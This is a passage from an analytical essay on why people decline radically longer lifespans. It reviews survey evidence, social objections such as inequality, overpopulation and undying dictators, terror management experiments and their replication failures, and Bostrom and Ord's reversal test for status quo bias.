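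Some countries do not fit this pattern. Indonesia, which the team did not count as holistic, had the same medians as Singapore, and in Sweden the pill added only 15 years. Some medians also changed a lot between the two studies. With the pill, China's fell from 199.5 to 120 and Peru's rose from 150 to 500. This is probably because many people write about 100, many others write "forever", and few write anything in between, so a small change in the sample can move the median by centuries. The difference between the American medians of 150 and 250 therefore means little, but both are far above Singapore's. However, culture cannot explain why Donner's panel and the American voters disagreed.

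### Ageing as a disease

In a poll published by an advocacy group, voters surveyed by Public Policy Polling were much keener on medical research than on long lives. The pollsters told them that leading scientists had identified cellular ageing as "the root cause of 9 of the 10 leading causes of death", giving examples such as heart disease, cancer and Alzheimer's. They then asked whether the voters supported research to treat cellular ageing in order to reverse, prevent or delay all of these diseases. About 80 per cent supported it and 9 per cent opposed it.

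That question is hard to say no to because it leaves out the cost and the possibility that people would live much longer, and it presents the scientific case as settled. Support was much lower when the voters had to set priorities. Only 32 per cent wanted longevity medicine to become the main focus of the National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of American medical research, while another 32 per cent did not and 36 per cent were unsure. In the 2026 *National Geographic* survey that McKeever reported, 62 per cent of respondents thought governments should not fund longevity research until everyone had basic healthcare.

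Still, the disease question may be closer to what geroscience can soon offer than a question about living to 120. Aparicio (2025), in *Public alignment with longevity biotechnology*, examined two decades of surveys and qualitative studies and concluded that they often emphasise longer life over gains in healthspan. A health ministry deciding whether to fund trials against frailty would learn little from Ruth's refusal to live to 120, and more from asking what she would pay for, and what she would cut, to delay dementia by five years.

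A recent experiment gives some idea of how much framing alone matters. Immordino, Macis and colleagues (2026), in *Human Enhancement Technologies*, showed 5,556 Americans descriptions of gene editing or implants that could improve skin, resistance to infection or mental performance. They randomly varied the details, including whether the technology would restore people to typical levels or take them beyond. About 53 per cent of respondents said they would adopt the technology they read about. The "beyond typical" version lowered adoption by about five percentage points, as much as replacing a 1 per cent risk of mild side effects with a 1 per cent risk of severe ones.

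The researchers then asked those who had declined an improvement in health or mental performance whether a larger benefit would change their minds. In the health scenarios they could ask for up to ten extra years of healthy life. About 28 per cent of everyone who read a health or performance scenario would not adopt the technology whatever the benefit. The "beyond typical" version raised this refusal by about nine percentage points, compared with 3.5 for severe side effects. None of the scenarios offered to slow ageing as a whole, so the figures may not apply to a treatment that did. But living to 120 is well beyond typical, and some people who turn it down may object to exceeding the human norm, in which case a promise of good health would not persuade them.

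### How much of the refusal is about frailty

In the United States, fear of frailty probably accounts for a substantial minority of refusals. The best estimate is two-fifths, from Donner's second survey. If the same proportion applied to Pew's 2013 respondents, a promise of health would have reduced refusals from 56 to about 34 per cent, and acceptances might have outnumbered them. This calculation is rough because it combines two different questions and relies on one short online survey by a team that was arguing for more research on ageing. In Britain, 60 per cent rejected living forever without a promise of health, and 42 per cent rejected it in the yes-or-no poll that included one. That is a fall of three-tenths, though the change in format may explain part of it.

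In much of East Asia, frailty seems to explain why people want 80 or 85 years instead of 100, but not why so few want 120. Hornsey's pill raised the median desired lifespan by 20 years in Singapore, between 15 and 19 in Hong Kong and 15 in Japan, but the median did not pass 100 in any of them. *How Long Would You Like to Live?* cites a 2018 internet survey of 1,500 Japanese people whose average desired lifespan was 77.1 years, below the life expectancy of either sex. People who worried about old age, illness or money tended to want fewer years. Removing the threat of illness would probably make many of them want a long ordinary lifespan, but not one beyond that.

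Donner's team suggested two further tests. One would check whether Pew's respondents, who mostly expected other people to accept the treatments, imagined that others would stay healthier than they would themselves. The other would check whether a promise of youthful health would reverse the majority view that life extension is bad for society. Both would help show whether expecting frailty also influences answers that do not mention it.

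A fifth of Donner's panel and a quarter of the second sample did not want to reach 120 even in good health, so an AI that attributed every refusal to fear of frailty would misread at least these people. The proportion who refuse is higher when the offer is more extreme. Futurism's *Only One Third of US Adults Would Take an Immortality Pill* describes a survey of about 900 American adults in which 33 per cent would take a pill to live forever at their current age, 42 per cent would not and 25 per cent were unsure. Some of the older respondents may have objected to staying 80 forever. That objection cannot explain YouGov's 2018 poll, in which 40 per cent of Britons did not want to live even to 100 with ageing halted and good health guaranteed.

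## The reasons people give, from fairness to overpopulation

Some people turn down a much longer life even when they are promised good health. Ruth could only answer yes or no to Pew's question, but other researchers have asked people for their reasons. Many of these reasons are about other people, such as those who could not afford the treatment or would have to live in a more crowded world.

### What Australians said in their own words

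The largest study of this kind is the Australian survey about a pill to delay ageing. Partridge's team reported the answers of its 605 respondents in *Ethical, social, and personal implications of extended human lifespan* (2009). Interviewers first told respondents that some scientists thought people could live to 150 or more, and that people would not become frail as early as they do now. According to *How Do People Feel about Life Extension?* (2010), a blog post that reproduces the script, respondents then rated their agreement with five statements, such as that living to 150 would have downsides for them personally. If they agreed at all, the interviewer asked why, and the researchers later sorted the explanations into themes. The table combines the blog's figures with those from the University of Queensland.

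| Statement | Agreed (%) | Most common explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits for me | 63 | Time with family (36%), time to achieve ambitions (31%), better health (21%) |
| Downsides for me | 80 | Longer ill health (34%), cost of living longer (16%), outliving family and friends (12%) |
| Benefits for society | 50 | More collective knowledge (26%), "important" people living longer (15%), more time to contribute (12%) |
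| Downsides for society | 78 | Overpopulation (40%), burden on healthcare and welfare (23%) |
| Ethical concerns | 58 | Unnaturalness, then effects on society and the environment |

Ill health was the most common personal worry, although respondents had just heard that the pill would delay frailty. Some may not have believed it. The pill also would not cure diseases, so people could reasonably have imagined living with a disease for decades. Only 5 per cent mentioned boredom.

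These figures don't show why people refuse. The interviewers asked everyone about downsides, including those who would take the pill, so a person might mention overpopulation only because it was the first drawback that came to mind. People also didn't always accept the pill when they saw a benefit. Since 63 per cent saw some benefit for themselves and only about 35 per cent would take it, at least 28 per cent of the sample saw a benefit and still did not say yes.

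### Students and older people

*Mixed views about radical life extension* (Alvarez, Mendoza and Danielson, 2015) reports a web survey in which 326 university students, mostly in Norway and the Philippines, answered five questions. They could write their own reason for each answer or vote for one someone else had posted. Half disagreed that radical life extension was a desirable goal for medical research, 13 per cent agreed and the rest were neutral. When asked whether they would use it themselves in old age, 39 per cent said no, 5 per cent said yes and 56 per cent were neutral. The most popular reason for being neutral, with 262 votes, was that they could not know how they would feel when they were old. Pew's interviewers did not offer a neutral answer, so some of Pew's refusals may come from people who would have chosen one.

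Of the votes for reasons to oppose life extension, 215 went to the view that growing old is a natural law, 197 to population growth, 124 to the danger of a stagnant society and 101 to the selfishness of prolonging one's own life. The votes show which reasons were popular, but not how many of the 326 students held them. The neutral reason, for example, received 262 votes, although only about 183 students gave a neutral answer. One of the five questions also asked whether population growth should concern us, so every student was prompted to consider it.

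In interviews, people give more conditions for wanting a longer life than a survey can record. *Community perceptions on the significant extension of life* (Underwood, Bartlett and colleagues, 2009) drew on 57 individual interviews and eight focus groups in Brisbane, with 72 participants in all. They ranged from people who would welcome a longer life to people who would not even consider it. Some reasoned mainly about their own lives and others about society, and Christians' belief in an afterlife also affected their interest. In an early announcement about the project, the University of Queensland (2006) reported that participants had asked whether their loved ones would live longer too and whether the extra years would be spent at work or in retirement, and Ruth's answer could change with each of these conditions.

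Social objections seem less prominent when researchers ask older people about their own futures. The gerontologist David Ekerdt and his colleagues interviewed 90 people aged 62 and over in Germany, China and the United States. According to Disabled World, the interviewees were reluctant to name an age they hoped to reach, and wanted longer lives "only if" they stayed healthy. For *To Each Their Own*, Chee and Bolt (2025) interviewed 20 residents of Malaysian senior living facilities, all with some functional limitation. One man had arrived with a 20-year plan and now wanted to enjoy small things each day. Another resident looked forward to many more years because staff provided care that would otherwise have burdened the children. Overpopulation may come up more often when researchers describe a technology that would change everyone's lifespan.

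### Whether discussion changes minds

Alvarez's team also tested whether discussion changed the students' answers. Classes watched a seven-minute video about life extension, discussed the arguments with their teachers and could then revise their answers on the website. Forty students reconsidered and five changed a response.

The students had already read background paragraphs with links to articles on both sides, so the discussion may have told them little new. Those who returned may also have differed from those who did not. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that most refusals would disappear after a good conversation. Many people in Donner's survey changed their answers once they were promised good health, but that promise improved the offer, while the students were reconsidering the same one.

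### Would only the rich benefit?

Pew Research Center found that about two-thirds of Americans expect that only the wealthy would get the treatments, and about as many told McKeever's pollsters that this worried them. Rich people already tend to live longer and in better health. An expensive treatment for ageing could widen this gap and create what *Too well to die; too ill to live* calls a "two-tiered longevity system".

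A related objection is about who should come first. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* (Savulescu, 2025) discusses the philosopher John Harris's "fair innings" argument that healthcare should try to give everyone a reasonable span of life before it gives anyone more. That span was about 70 years when Harris wrote and might now be 80. A health ministry that accepted this would not pay for one person's 110th year while others were dying at 50. The public seems to have similar sympathies. In a survey about ventilators, Savulescu's group found strong support for saving a younger patient over an older one even if both would live equally long afterwards. But the argument only sets an order of priority, and Harris himself thinks we have a duty to extend life as far as possible.

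Unequal access is normally a reason to widen access. When a health service cannot afford a new cancer drug for everyone, patients campaign for more funding, and nobody suggests taking it away from those who have it. If only one person in ten could afford a treatment for ageing, a ban would shorten that person's life and do nothing for the other nine. In the Lifespan News interview *João Pedro de Magalhães on the Ethics of Longevity*, the ageing researcher points out that antibiotics were once so scarce that doctors recovered them from patients' urine to use again. He expects demand to make longevity treatments cheap as well. The comparison may be too hopeful. His interviewer suggested that people might need many treatments from a young age, which would cost far more than a course of antibiotics, and de Magalhães agreed that nobody yet knows how early treatment would have to start.

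The case against a ban also assumes that the other nine people are no worse off when the tenth lives longer. Some students in Alvarez's study disagreed. One, whose reason received 97 votes, expected people to keep the same job for a century, making it hard for the young to find work and creating a class division between old and young. Wealth could also widen that division. A fortune growing by 3 per cent a year after inflation would more than triple if its owner lived another 40 years. If the owner died instead, the heirs would usually divide the estate, often after the government had taxed it.

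Wider access would not prevent these harms, and could worsen the job shortage because more old workers would stay on. The obvious remedies are inheritance taxes and rules about retirement. These harms are therefore a reason to oppose the treatment only for people who doubt such rules would work, for instance because they think the old and rich would block them.

No experiment seems to have tested whether support for radical life extension rises when people are promised equal access. Researchers could tell a random half of respondents that the public health service would offer the treatment free to anyone who wanted it, tell the other half nothing about access, and compare support between the two groups. Pew found that 79 per cent of Americans think everyone who wants the treatments should be able to get them, but they may think that about any medicine, including one they would refuse. The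 promise could even put off people who worry mainly about overpopulation, since many more people would take the treatment.

### How much would the population grow?

Longer lives would make the population larger, but they would not by themselves make it grow forever. If the number of births stays the same, a country's population eventually equals its yearly births multiplied by the average lifespan. If the average lifespan rose from 80 to 120 years, a country with a million births a year would grow from 80 million people to 120 million and then stop growing.

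Whether it keeps growing depends on births. Suppose each generation is three-quarters the size of the one before, which is roughly what happens when women have 1.6 children on average. If the first generation has *N* members and nobody ever dies, the total approaches

$$N\left(1 + 0.75 + 0.75^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{N}{1 - 0.75} = 4N$$

This population would therefore not grow without limit even if nobody died. If each generation is larger than the last, however, a population grows indefinitely even when everyone dies at 80.

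In 2010 the demographers Leonid Gavrilov and Natalia Gavrilova projected Sweden's population if birth rates stayed at their 2005 level and nobody aged after 60, so that a person of 150 was no more likely to die in a given year than a person of 60. After a hundred years the population had grown by only about a fifth, from 9.1 to 11.0 million. *Immortality Reconsidered*, a review of anti-ageing medicine for plastic surgeons, cites models of this scenario as evidence that even radical life extension would not be a demographic catastrophe.

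That conclusion is reasonable for countries like Sweden, where women have too few children to replace the population, but it doesn't apply to countries with high birth rates. Birth rates might also rise. A treatment that slowed ageing could delay menopause, and a couple with forty more healthy years might decide to have another child.

More recent projections estimate the effect of smaller gains. *Investments in health and mortality reduction to address population decline* compares countries' expected populations in 2050 with what they would be if death rates matched Japan's. China would have 1,413 million people instead of 1,327 million, slightly fewer than the 1,426 million it had in 2021. Bulgaria would have 6.3 million instead of 5.5 million, still below its 2021 population of 6.9 million. Bangladesh would grow from 168 million to 228 million, but it would reach 213 million even at its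 expected death rates. For many countries the worry is now a shrinking population, and at least 28 of them would lose fewer people by matching Japan's death rates than by immediately raising births to replacement level.

Some environmentalists object even where births are falling, because people who live longer also consume for longer. Han and de Magalhães, in *The ethics case for longevity science*, reply that a succession of short lives can use as many resources as fewer long ones. But this holds only if people have fewer children when they live longer. If births stay the same, people who live to 120 use 50% more than people who live to 80, unless they consume less each year. Their better argument is that governments should deal with scarce resources directly. We don't ban cancer treatments on the grounds that survivors will need food and housing. De Magalhães nevertheless conceded to Lifespan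 News that overpopulation is already a problem and that lower mortality would make it worse.

Whether longer lives would strain healthcare and pensions depends largely on whether people would work for longer. In Pew's survey, 44 per cent of respondents expected a more productive economy and 53 per cent disagreed. Economists were more optimistic when asked the same question, with about 48 per cent agreeing and 33 per cent disagreeing, according to Bet On It's *Life Extension*.

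If the population became too large, Harris and de Magalhães would both rather reduce births than let people die. One student in Alvarez's study saw this as an injustice in itself, because future generations "must be denied life" so that we can stay longer. Han and de Magalhães answer that people who already exist matter more than people who might never be born. They draw on the person-affecting view in ethics, which holds that an act can be good or bad only if it is good or bad for some particular person. On that view, which demographic projections cannot prove or disprove, a child who is never conceived loses nothing.

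### Longer lives or more lives

Savulescu and his colleagues asked 198 members of the British public to choose between possible future worlds, some with fewer people living longer lives and others with more people living shorter ones.

| Fewer people, longer lives | More people, shorter lives | Chose longer lives (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million living 100 years | 64 million living 75 years | 69 |
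| 2 million living 200 years | 64 million living 100 years | 52 |
| 2 million living 200 years | 8 million living 150 years | 36 |

In the first choice, most respondents preferred the smaller population, even though the larger one would have 24 times as many years of life in total. In the last choice, most preferred the larger population, which would have only three times as many. The respondents seem to have cared a great deal about raising lifespans from 75 to 100 and much less about raising them from 150 to 200. Savulescu says preferences began to shift at a lifespan of about 150 years.

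He describes the research as unpublished, and its small sample gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The true figure behind the 52 per cent could easily be below half, though the other two results are too far from half to be due to chance. Respondents may also have had reasons unrelated to lifespan. Britain has nearly 70 million people, and some may have chosen a world of 2 million for its empty countryside. But 8 million would leave plenty of countryside too, which could be why people were more willing to choose the larger population in the last case.

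Still, the survey suggests that people who worry about overpopulation do not necessarily want to prevent it by keeping lives short. Most of these respondents would accept a far smaller population if people lived to 100. However, they were choosing for strangers in an imaginary world, and someone who approves of a population that lives to 150 may want to die at 90 themselves. Savulescu favours collective reflective equilibrium, a method that adjusts public values and ethical theories until they fit together. He would not turn survey answers like these directly into policy.

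### Rulers who never grow old

The students who feared stagnation thought old people would hold on to their positions and their ideas. One wrote, "Death, if nothing else, ensures motion." The danger is greatest with dictators, because death may be the only way their subjects can be rid of them. In 2025 an open microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing how long people might live, and Lifespan News asked de Magalhães about the problem. He called it a valid concern with no easy solution, and agreed that AI-powered surveillance could make such rulers harder to remove.

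He also gave some reasons for hope. A much smaller share of the world's people live under dictatorships than a century or two ago. And dictatorships often survive a dictator's death, as in North Korea, where power has passed from father to son. But sometimes a death does matter, as in Spain, which became a democracy within a few years of Franco's death in 1975.

Defenders of life extension also point to historical data on how long dictators stay in power. Coups, revolts and lost wars remove many of them before they die of old age. If a ruler who did not age had a 5 per cent chance of losing power each year, he would last 20 years on average, and only about one such ruler in 170 would last a century. But if 2 per cent of dictators found a way to make themselves almost impossible to overthrow, those few could rule for a thousand years, even though the typical reign might hardly change. The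 historical data cannot rule this out, because they cover only rulers who aged.

This objection is harder to answer than the one about overpopulation, since dictators don't have to obey term limits. But it only weakly supports a ban. Ordinary people would lose decades of life, and a dictator with his own laboratories could probably get the treatment anyway.

### Refusing for oneself and objecting to a policy

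Most of these social objections concern what would happen if many people lived much longer, but Ruth's own decision would barely affect the world's population. So she could think the treatments bad for society and take them anyway, just as someone might drive to work while wishing fewer people did. In Pew's survey, about 7 per cent of the whole sample said the treatments would be bad for society but that they would want them. About 12 per cent thought the treatments would be good for society but did not say they would want them.

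In Singapore, Rosenthal and colleagues found that people who agreed that widespread use of the medicines would leave "too many old people to take care of" were more willing to take them. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Perhaps people who expected the medicines to work also expected more old people as a result. People with moral or ethical concerns were less willing, as predicted. In Australia, by contrast, people who worried about harm to society were less willing to take Partridge's pill. The Australians were considering lives of 150 years, whereas the Singaporeans were considering existing medicines that the researchers had described as safe for most people.

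Older people can also be both enthusiastic and worried about life extension. *On Attitudes Towards Longevity* (Fight Aging!, 2008) quotes a study in which older adults were less likely than younger ones to reject life extension as pointless or unnatural, and more likely to see great advantages in it. But they were also more likely to agree that it would strain healthcare and exhaust society's resources.

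People who refuse a treatment for themselves often do not want to deny it to others. Many Australians supported research into a pill they would not take, and in the American experiment on gene editing and implants, most people who would never adopt the technology did not want to forbid it for others. If Ruth refuses because she thinks the planet is too crowded, the Swedish projection might persuade her that her neighbours should have the treatment, but she might still not want it herself.

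## Psychological experiments on whether the refusal is rationalisation

Suppose Ruth opposes life extension because of overpopulation, then learns that longer lives would barely enlarge her country's population, and still opposes it. Some supporters of life extension would conclude that overpopulation was never her real reason. They think people learned to call ageing and death good because they have always known they must age and die, and only afterwards came up with arguments about crowding, boredom and nature. Psychologists can test parts of this claim because it is about how people think.

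### The trance, the dragon and the sour grapes

De Grey calls public resistance to life extension a "pro-aging trance". In *Aubrey de Grey Responds* (2005), he argued that ageing is horrible and until recently looked unavoidable, so people sensibly put it out of their minds, "however absurd the logical contortions required". He compared them to a stage hypnotist's subjects, who sincerely justify whatever false statement the hypnotist has planted. In Cato Unbound's *Old People Are People Too* (2007), he likened his opponents to a child hiding in a wardrobe with two doors. They won't discuss whether medicine could defeat ageing because they are sure it would be undesirable, and they won't discuss whether it would be desirable because they are sure it is impossible. He also treats the expectation of a long, frail old age as a symptom of the trance.

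If de Grey is right that people refuse life extension to protect a comforting conclusion, those who lose one argument should find another and keep refusing. But when Donner's team removed the worry about frailty by promising a young mind and body, most of the people who had chosen to die at 85 switched to 120 or more. Their first choice looks more like a mistake than a rationalisation, although an imaginary offer may be too remote to disturb anyone's peace of mind.

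The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar charge in his story *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2002). A dragon that nobody can kill demands ten thousand people every evening, and later a hundred thousand. The victims are always old, though in this world the old are as healthy as the young. Over the centuries people stop resisting. Priests promise another life free of the dragon, orators explain that being eaten is part of being human, and others point out that the dragon keeps the population down. Almost everyone is afraid, although many deny it in public. Then a scholar of the dragon shows that a new material can pierce its scales. Support for building a missile grows slowly until people realise that their own turn will come before the missile is finished, and then building it becomes everyone's first concern. Bostrom's moral is that resignation was a harmless comfort while nobody could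 do anything about ageing, but now holds up research that could save lives.

The fable can't show that death is like the dragon, and a reader who thinks a good life should end will reject the comparison. But it does predict that people will turn against ageing as a treatment starts to look feasible.

Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, gave the general idea its best-known treatment in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title refers to the fable of a fox who decides that some grapes are sour because he cannot reach them. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, meaning a preference shaped by what seems attainable. He distinguishes it from character planning, in which people deliberately train themselves to be content with what they have, as the Stoics advised, whereas the fox doesn't notice his change of mind. Adaptive preferences also differ from preferences that people learn from experience.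 A woman who has lived in both a city and a village and prefers the city will probably go on preferring it wherever she lives, but the fox should want the grapes again once he can reach them.

De Grey and Bostrom both attribute the refusal to fear, so on their accounts it should be linked to fear of death. Elster's sour-grapes explanation does not require fear. If people simply adjust their wishes to the lifespan they see around them, the ages they want to reach should follow life expectancy, but the two are only loosely related. Black Americans in Pew's survey wanted longer lives than white Americans despite their lower life expectancy, and the Japanese sample wanted fewer years than they could expect. Still, few of Pew's respondents named an age above 100 before the interviewer had described any treatment, and such adjustment would also produce that result.

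### What happens when researchers remind people of death

Most experiments on fear and life extension draw on terror management theory, which psychologists developed from the work of the anthropologist Ernest Becker. According to the theory, as summarised in *Death anxiety in the time of COVID-19*, people have two defences against the terror of knowing that they will die. One is a cultural worldview, such as a religion or a national tradition, that gives life meaning and permanence. The other is self-esteem, which people earn by living up to that worldview.

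*Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) describes the standard experiment. One group writes about their own death and another about something neutral, such as watching television. After a distracting task, everyone rates essays that praise or criticise their country, as well as the essays' writers. The theory predicts that people who have just thought about death will favour the patriotic essay more strongly. Researchers call the reminder of death "mortality salience" and the reaction "worldview defence".

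The theory's prediction about life extension isn't obvious. A reminder of death might make people cling to the traditional view that death is natural, or to the promise of heaven, and so reject the treatment. It might equally make them want the treatment, since postponing death is another way to reduce their fear of it.

Uri Lifshin and colleagues found in *Mortality salience, religiosity, and indefinite life extension* (2018) that, among people who were not very religious, a reminder of death weakened belief in an afterlife and raised support for extending life indefinitely. Reading an essay that presented indefinite life extension as plausible had the same two effects. The fall in afterlife belief statistically accounted for the rise in support, but this kind of analysis can't establish which changed first.

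People wanted more life once the essay made it seem attainable, as Bostrom and Elster would expect. The effect of the reminder fits de Grey's trance less well. If people praise death to keep their fear down, frightening them should make them praise it more, but these people became keener to avoid it. A defender of de Grey could answer that the reminder broke the trance by forcing them to think about the subject. But he would then have to say in advance which reminders deepen the trance and which break it, or no result could count against him.

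The prospect of a longer life may itself be comforting. *Natural, But Not Supernatural, Literal Immortality Affirmation Attenuates Mortality Salience Effects* (Vail, Soenke and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments with atheists. In one, 382 people read material that either supported or denied an afterlife. In the other, 360 read about either an afterlife or medicine that could extend life indefinitely. Some then thought about death and others about a control topic, and all had a chance to defend their secular worldview. Thinking about death made people defend it more strongly if they had read about an afterlife, but not if they had read about the medicine. According to terror management theory, the atheists who read about medicine had less need of comfort. However, the second experiment compared medicine only with an afterlife. The article about an afterlife might have annoyed the atheists,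 and an article about an unrelated technology might have had the same effect as the one about medicine. The researchers also didn't measure whether anyone wanted a longer life.

### The experiment with 110 students

Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues included a neutral article in an experiment they ran in 2013 and published in 2024 as *Afterlife Beliefs, Life Extension and Gender*. They asked 110 American undergraduates, 76 women and 34 men, to write about their own deaths and then fill in some unrelated questionnaires. Each student next read one of three articles, on life extension, consciousness after death or the neutral topic, teleportation. In the life extension article, students read that biological immortality was "within our reach" and that people under 30 would be able to live for up to 1,000 years. The researchers attributed this article to Sherwin Nuland, a surgeon and writer who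 actually thought people should die by about 120.

The students then completed 20 word fragments with the first word that came to mind. Six of these could become either a neutral word or one connected with death. For example, "COFF_ _" could become "coffee" or "coffin". The table gives the average number of death words.

| Article | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Life extension | 1.58 | 2.36 |
| Consciousness after death | 2.65 | 1.97 |
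| Teleportation | 2.13 | 2.13 |

Men who had read about life extension produced significantly fewer death words than men who had read about the afterlife (p = 0.006). The comparison with teleportation matters more, because it would show whether life extension is comforting in itself, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.206). The paper's summary nevertheless states that the article reduced thoughts of death among men "compared to the control condition". None of the differences among women was significant. With only 34 men spread over three groups, a few students thinking of "coffee" instead of a death word could have changed the result, as the researchers largely acknowledge. They had not registered their analysis in advance and call for larger replications.

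The evidence that men and women might differ is stronger. *Women Want the Heavens, Men Want the Earth* (2019), by Lifshin, Helm and colleagues, reports four questionnaire studies of 5,000 undergraduates in total. In each study, men supported life extension more than women did, and women believed more strongly in an afterlife. Religiosity explained only part of the difference in support, so women's refusal probably isn't fully explained by an expectation of living on in heaven. Attitudes to science also explained part of the difference in the one study that measured them. Because the studies relied on questionnaires alone, they can't show that religious belief caused anyone to refuse.

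### Whether the reminders work at all

These experiments rely on a method that has since come into serious doubt. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), Klein, Cook and colleagues repeated a 1994 experiment in which Americans who had thought about their own death more strongly preferred the writer of a pro-American essay. The organisers expected the effect to replicate and wanted to test whether expert advice makes replications more successful. About half of the 21 laboratories, which tested more than 2,200 people in total, followed a procedure worked out with some of the original researchers, while the rest designed their own from the published description. Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff reported that neither group reproduced the effect. They called this "the worst possible outcome" because it left them unable to answer their question about expertise.

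Lakens (2022) reports results for 1,550 participants at 17 laboratories. People who had thought about death differed from the control group by 0.07 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17). If the effect exists in this design, it is probably too small to explain why anyone turns down 40 more years of life.

Defenders of the theory had two main replies. First, the laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump, when Americans may have been thinking about their country in unusual ways. At least one of the original authors had warned that he would not run the study at that time. Second, Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski, the last of whom helped to found the theory, objected that the organisers had not followed their own plan. The three critics read it as requiring at least 40 people per group in each laboratory.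 When they kept only the laboratories that met this minimum, they found a significant effect.

Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, then analysed the data under 45 combinations of rules for excluding participants or laboratories. Some combinations included only white, American-born participants who identified strongly with the United States, because the original researchers had suggested the effect might be limited to them. Most of the analyses gave evidence against an effect, not just a lack of evidence for one. The positive result therefore seems to depend on one way of choosing the data. The objection about the election could still be right, but an effect that vanishes in an election year would poorly explain a refusal that pollsters find year after year.

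Other attempts have failed too. *Are we truly special and unique?* (Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues, 2019) tested 128 volunteers and could not confirm that reminders of death make people like an essay on how humans differ from animals more. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* did not find that such reminders made 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans more patriotic. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) combined 64 published results on whether reminders of death make people follow whichever social norm is on their minds. The average effect was 0.34 standard deviations, but estimates that corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive findings ranged from −0.36 to 0.15.

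The evidence is better for one part of the theory, that reminders of death bring death-related words to mind. Rife et al. (2025) tested 3,447 people at 22 laboratories in 11 countries and found this effect, which was larger when people did the word task immediately after the reminder. This supports the kind of measure Lifshin's team used with the 110 students, but not their use of a delay before it. The study also doesn't show whether having death in mind changes what people value.

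*Many Labs 4* didn't test attitudes to life extension, so its failure to replicate the effect of death reminders doesn't directly refute the 2018 experiments. But those experiments used the same kind of reminder and found an effect only in less religious people, and a result confined to one subgroup is more likely to be a fluke. Two founders of terror management theory, Greenberg and Pyszczynski, also worked on the 2018 experiments. The essay on plausible life extension is the more promising part of that work, because its effect doesn't depend on frightening anyone.

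### If longer would be worse, would shorter be better?

People can also favour the present lifespan merely because it is the present one. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the existing state of affairs. In one of their examples, researchers offered the same six combinations of reliability and price to two groups of Californian electricity customers, one of which had a much more reliable supply than the other. In the group with the reliable supply, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3 per cent chose to keep their less reliable supply and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable one. The two groups are unlikely to have had such different preferences before they received their electricity service.

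To detect this bias, Bostrom and Ord propose what they call the reversal test. When people think it would be bad to increase something, ask them whether it would be good to reduce it. If they reject that too, they are claiming that the present amount is better than any nearby amount. For lifespan, if *V*(*L*) is how good things would be overall when people typically live for *L* years, the claim is

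$$V(80-d) < V(80) > V(80+d)$$

for small changes *d*. Most points on a curve are not peaks, so it would be a coincidence if the lifespan we happen to have were one. The person who makes the claim therefore owes an explanation, and if none is forthcoming we may suspect status quo bias.

The President's Council on Bioethics, which Leon Kass chaired, came close to applying the test to itself. In *Beyond Therapy*, the council raised many worries about longer lives, then asked whether it should want to undo some of the past century's gains. It said that it would not, but that it did not consider the present average lifespan ideal either. American life expectancy had risen by 30 years over that century, so a council with the same worries in 1900 might have defended a lifespan of about 50 years just as sincerely. The council pointed out that the maximum lifespan had hardly changed, but Bostrom and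 Ord reply that one can ask the same question about the maximum.

### The best answers to the reversal test

One answer is that evolution has already given us the right lifespan. In *Nature Knew What It Was Doing* (Cato Unbound, 2007), a reply to de Grey, the bioethicist Daniel Callahan wrote that natural selection made us grow old and die because the species' "survival and vitality" required it. This would explain why longer and shorter lives were both worse. But natural selection favours traits that leave more descendants, and those traits need not make people's lives go well. Our surroundings have also changed. Bostrom and Ord give the example of a sweet tooth, which helped our ancestors avoid starvation and now contributes to diabetes.

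Another answer is that changing the lifespan in either direction would be disruptive, because people plan careers, pensions and marriages around lives of roughly the present length. This is a good reason to move slowly, but the disruption would happen once and people would go on having the extra years. Opponents can also appeal to risk, since nobody knows what a society of 120-year-olds would be like. But uncertainty favours the present lifespan only if the possible losses outweigh the possible gains, and the gains may be harder to imagine than the losses.

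Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test to deal with such answers together. Suppose that pollution is about to make everyone age faster and die at 40, and that doctors can offset it with a treatment that adds 40 years. Nearly everyone would want the treatment. A generation later the pollution clears, and life expectancy rises to 120. Should the government bring back the pollution, or encourage heavy smoking, to return the average to 80? If not, a lifespan of 120 seems to be acceptable, even with the disruption and the risk.

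This is the strongest form of the test, but people may refuse to restore the poison because they think it wrong to poison anyone. Bostrom and Ord allow for such objections and limit their argument to whether the consequences are good. De Grey overlooked the same distinction, between an outcome and the act that brings it about, when he mocked Nuland, who favoured a maximum lifespan of about 120 years. He doubted that Nuland, in good health at 119, would remember to put a cyanide pill by his bed for his next birthday. But someone who declines a drug that would keep him alive is not obliged to kill himself.

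Most of Pew's respondents have a simpler answer, because they did not say that the present lifespan was best. Their median ideal was 90, so many of them would welcome a small increase and object only to a large one. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that their test is less conclusive for large changes, because the ideal lifespan is much more likely to lie somewhere between 80 and 120 than exactly at 80. The minority who named 78 or less also pass the test, since they did prefer a shorter life. Anyone whose ideal is 90 can still be asked why 95 would be worse, but "because I expect to be ill by then" is a reason and not a bias. Consistent with that, Hornsey's pill of eternal youth raised the median ideal.

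The test was also designed for judgements about what is good for society. Bostrom and Ord say it can be applied to personal decisions, but another experiment they discuss shows why this is harder. Researchers gave some students a mug and others a bar of chocolate, and about 90 per cent declined to swap. Bostrom and Ord accept that the students might have become attached to their gifts, which isn't irrational. Ruth may be attached to a life of about the usual length in the same way. If she had no reason for her belief that 80 years is best for humanity, an AI could call it a bias, but she doesn't need a reason to be fond of the kind of life she knows.

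### Imagining oneself at 150

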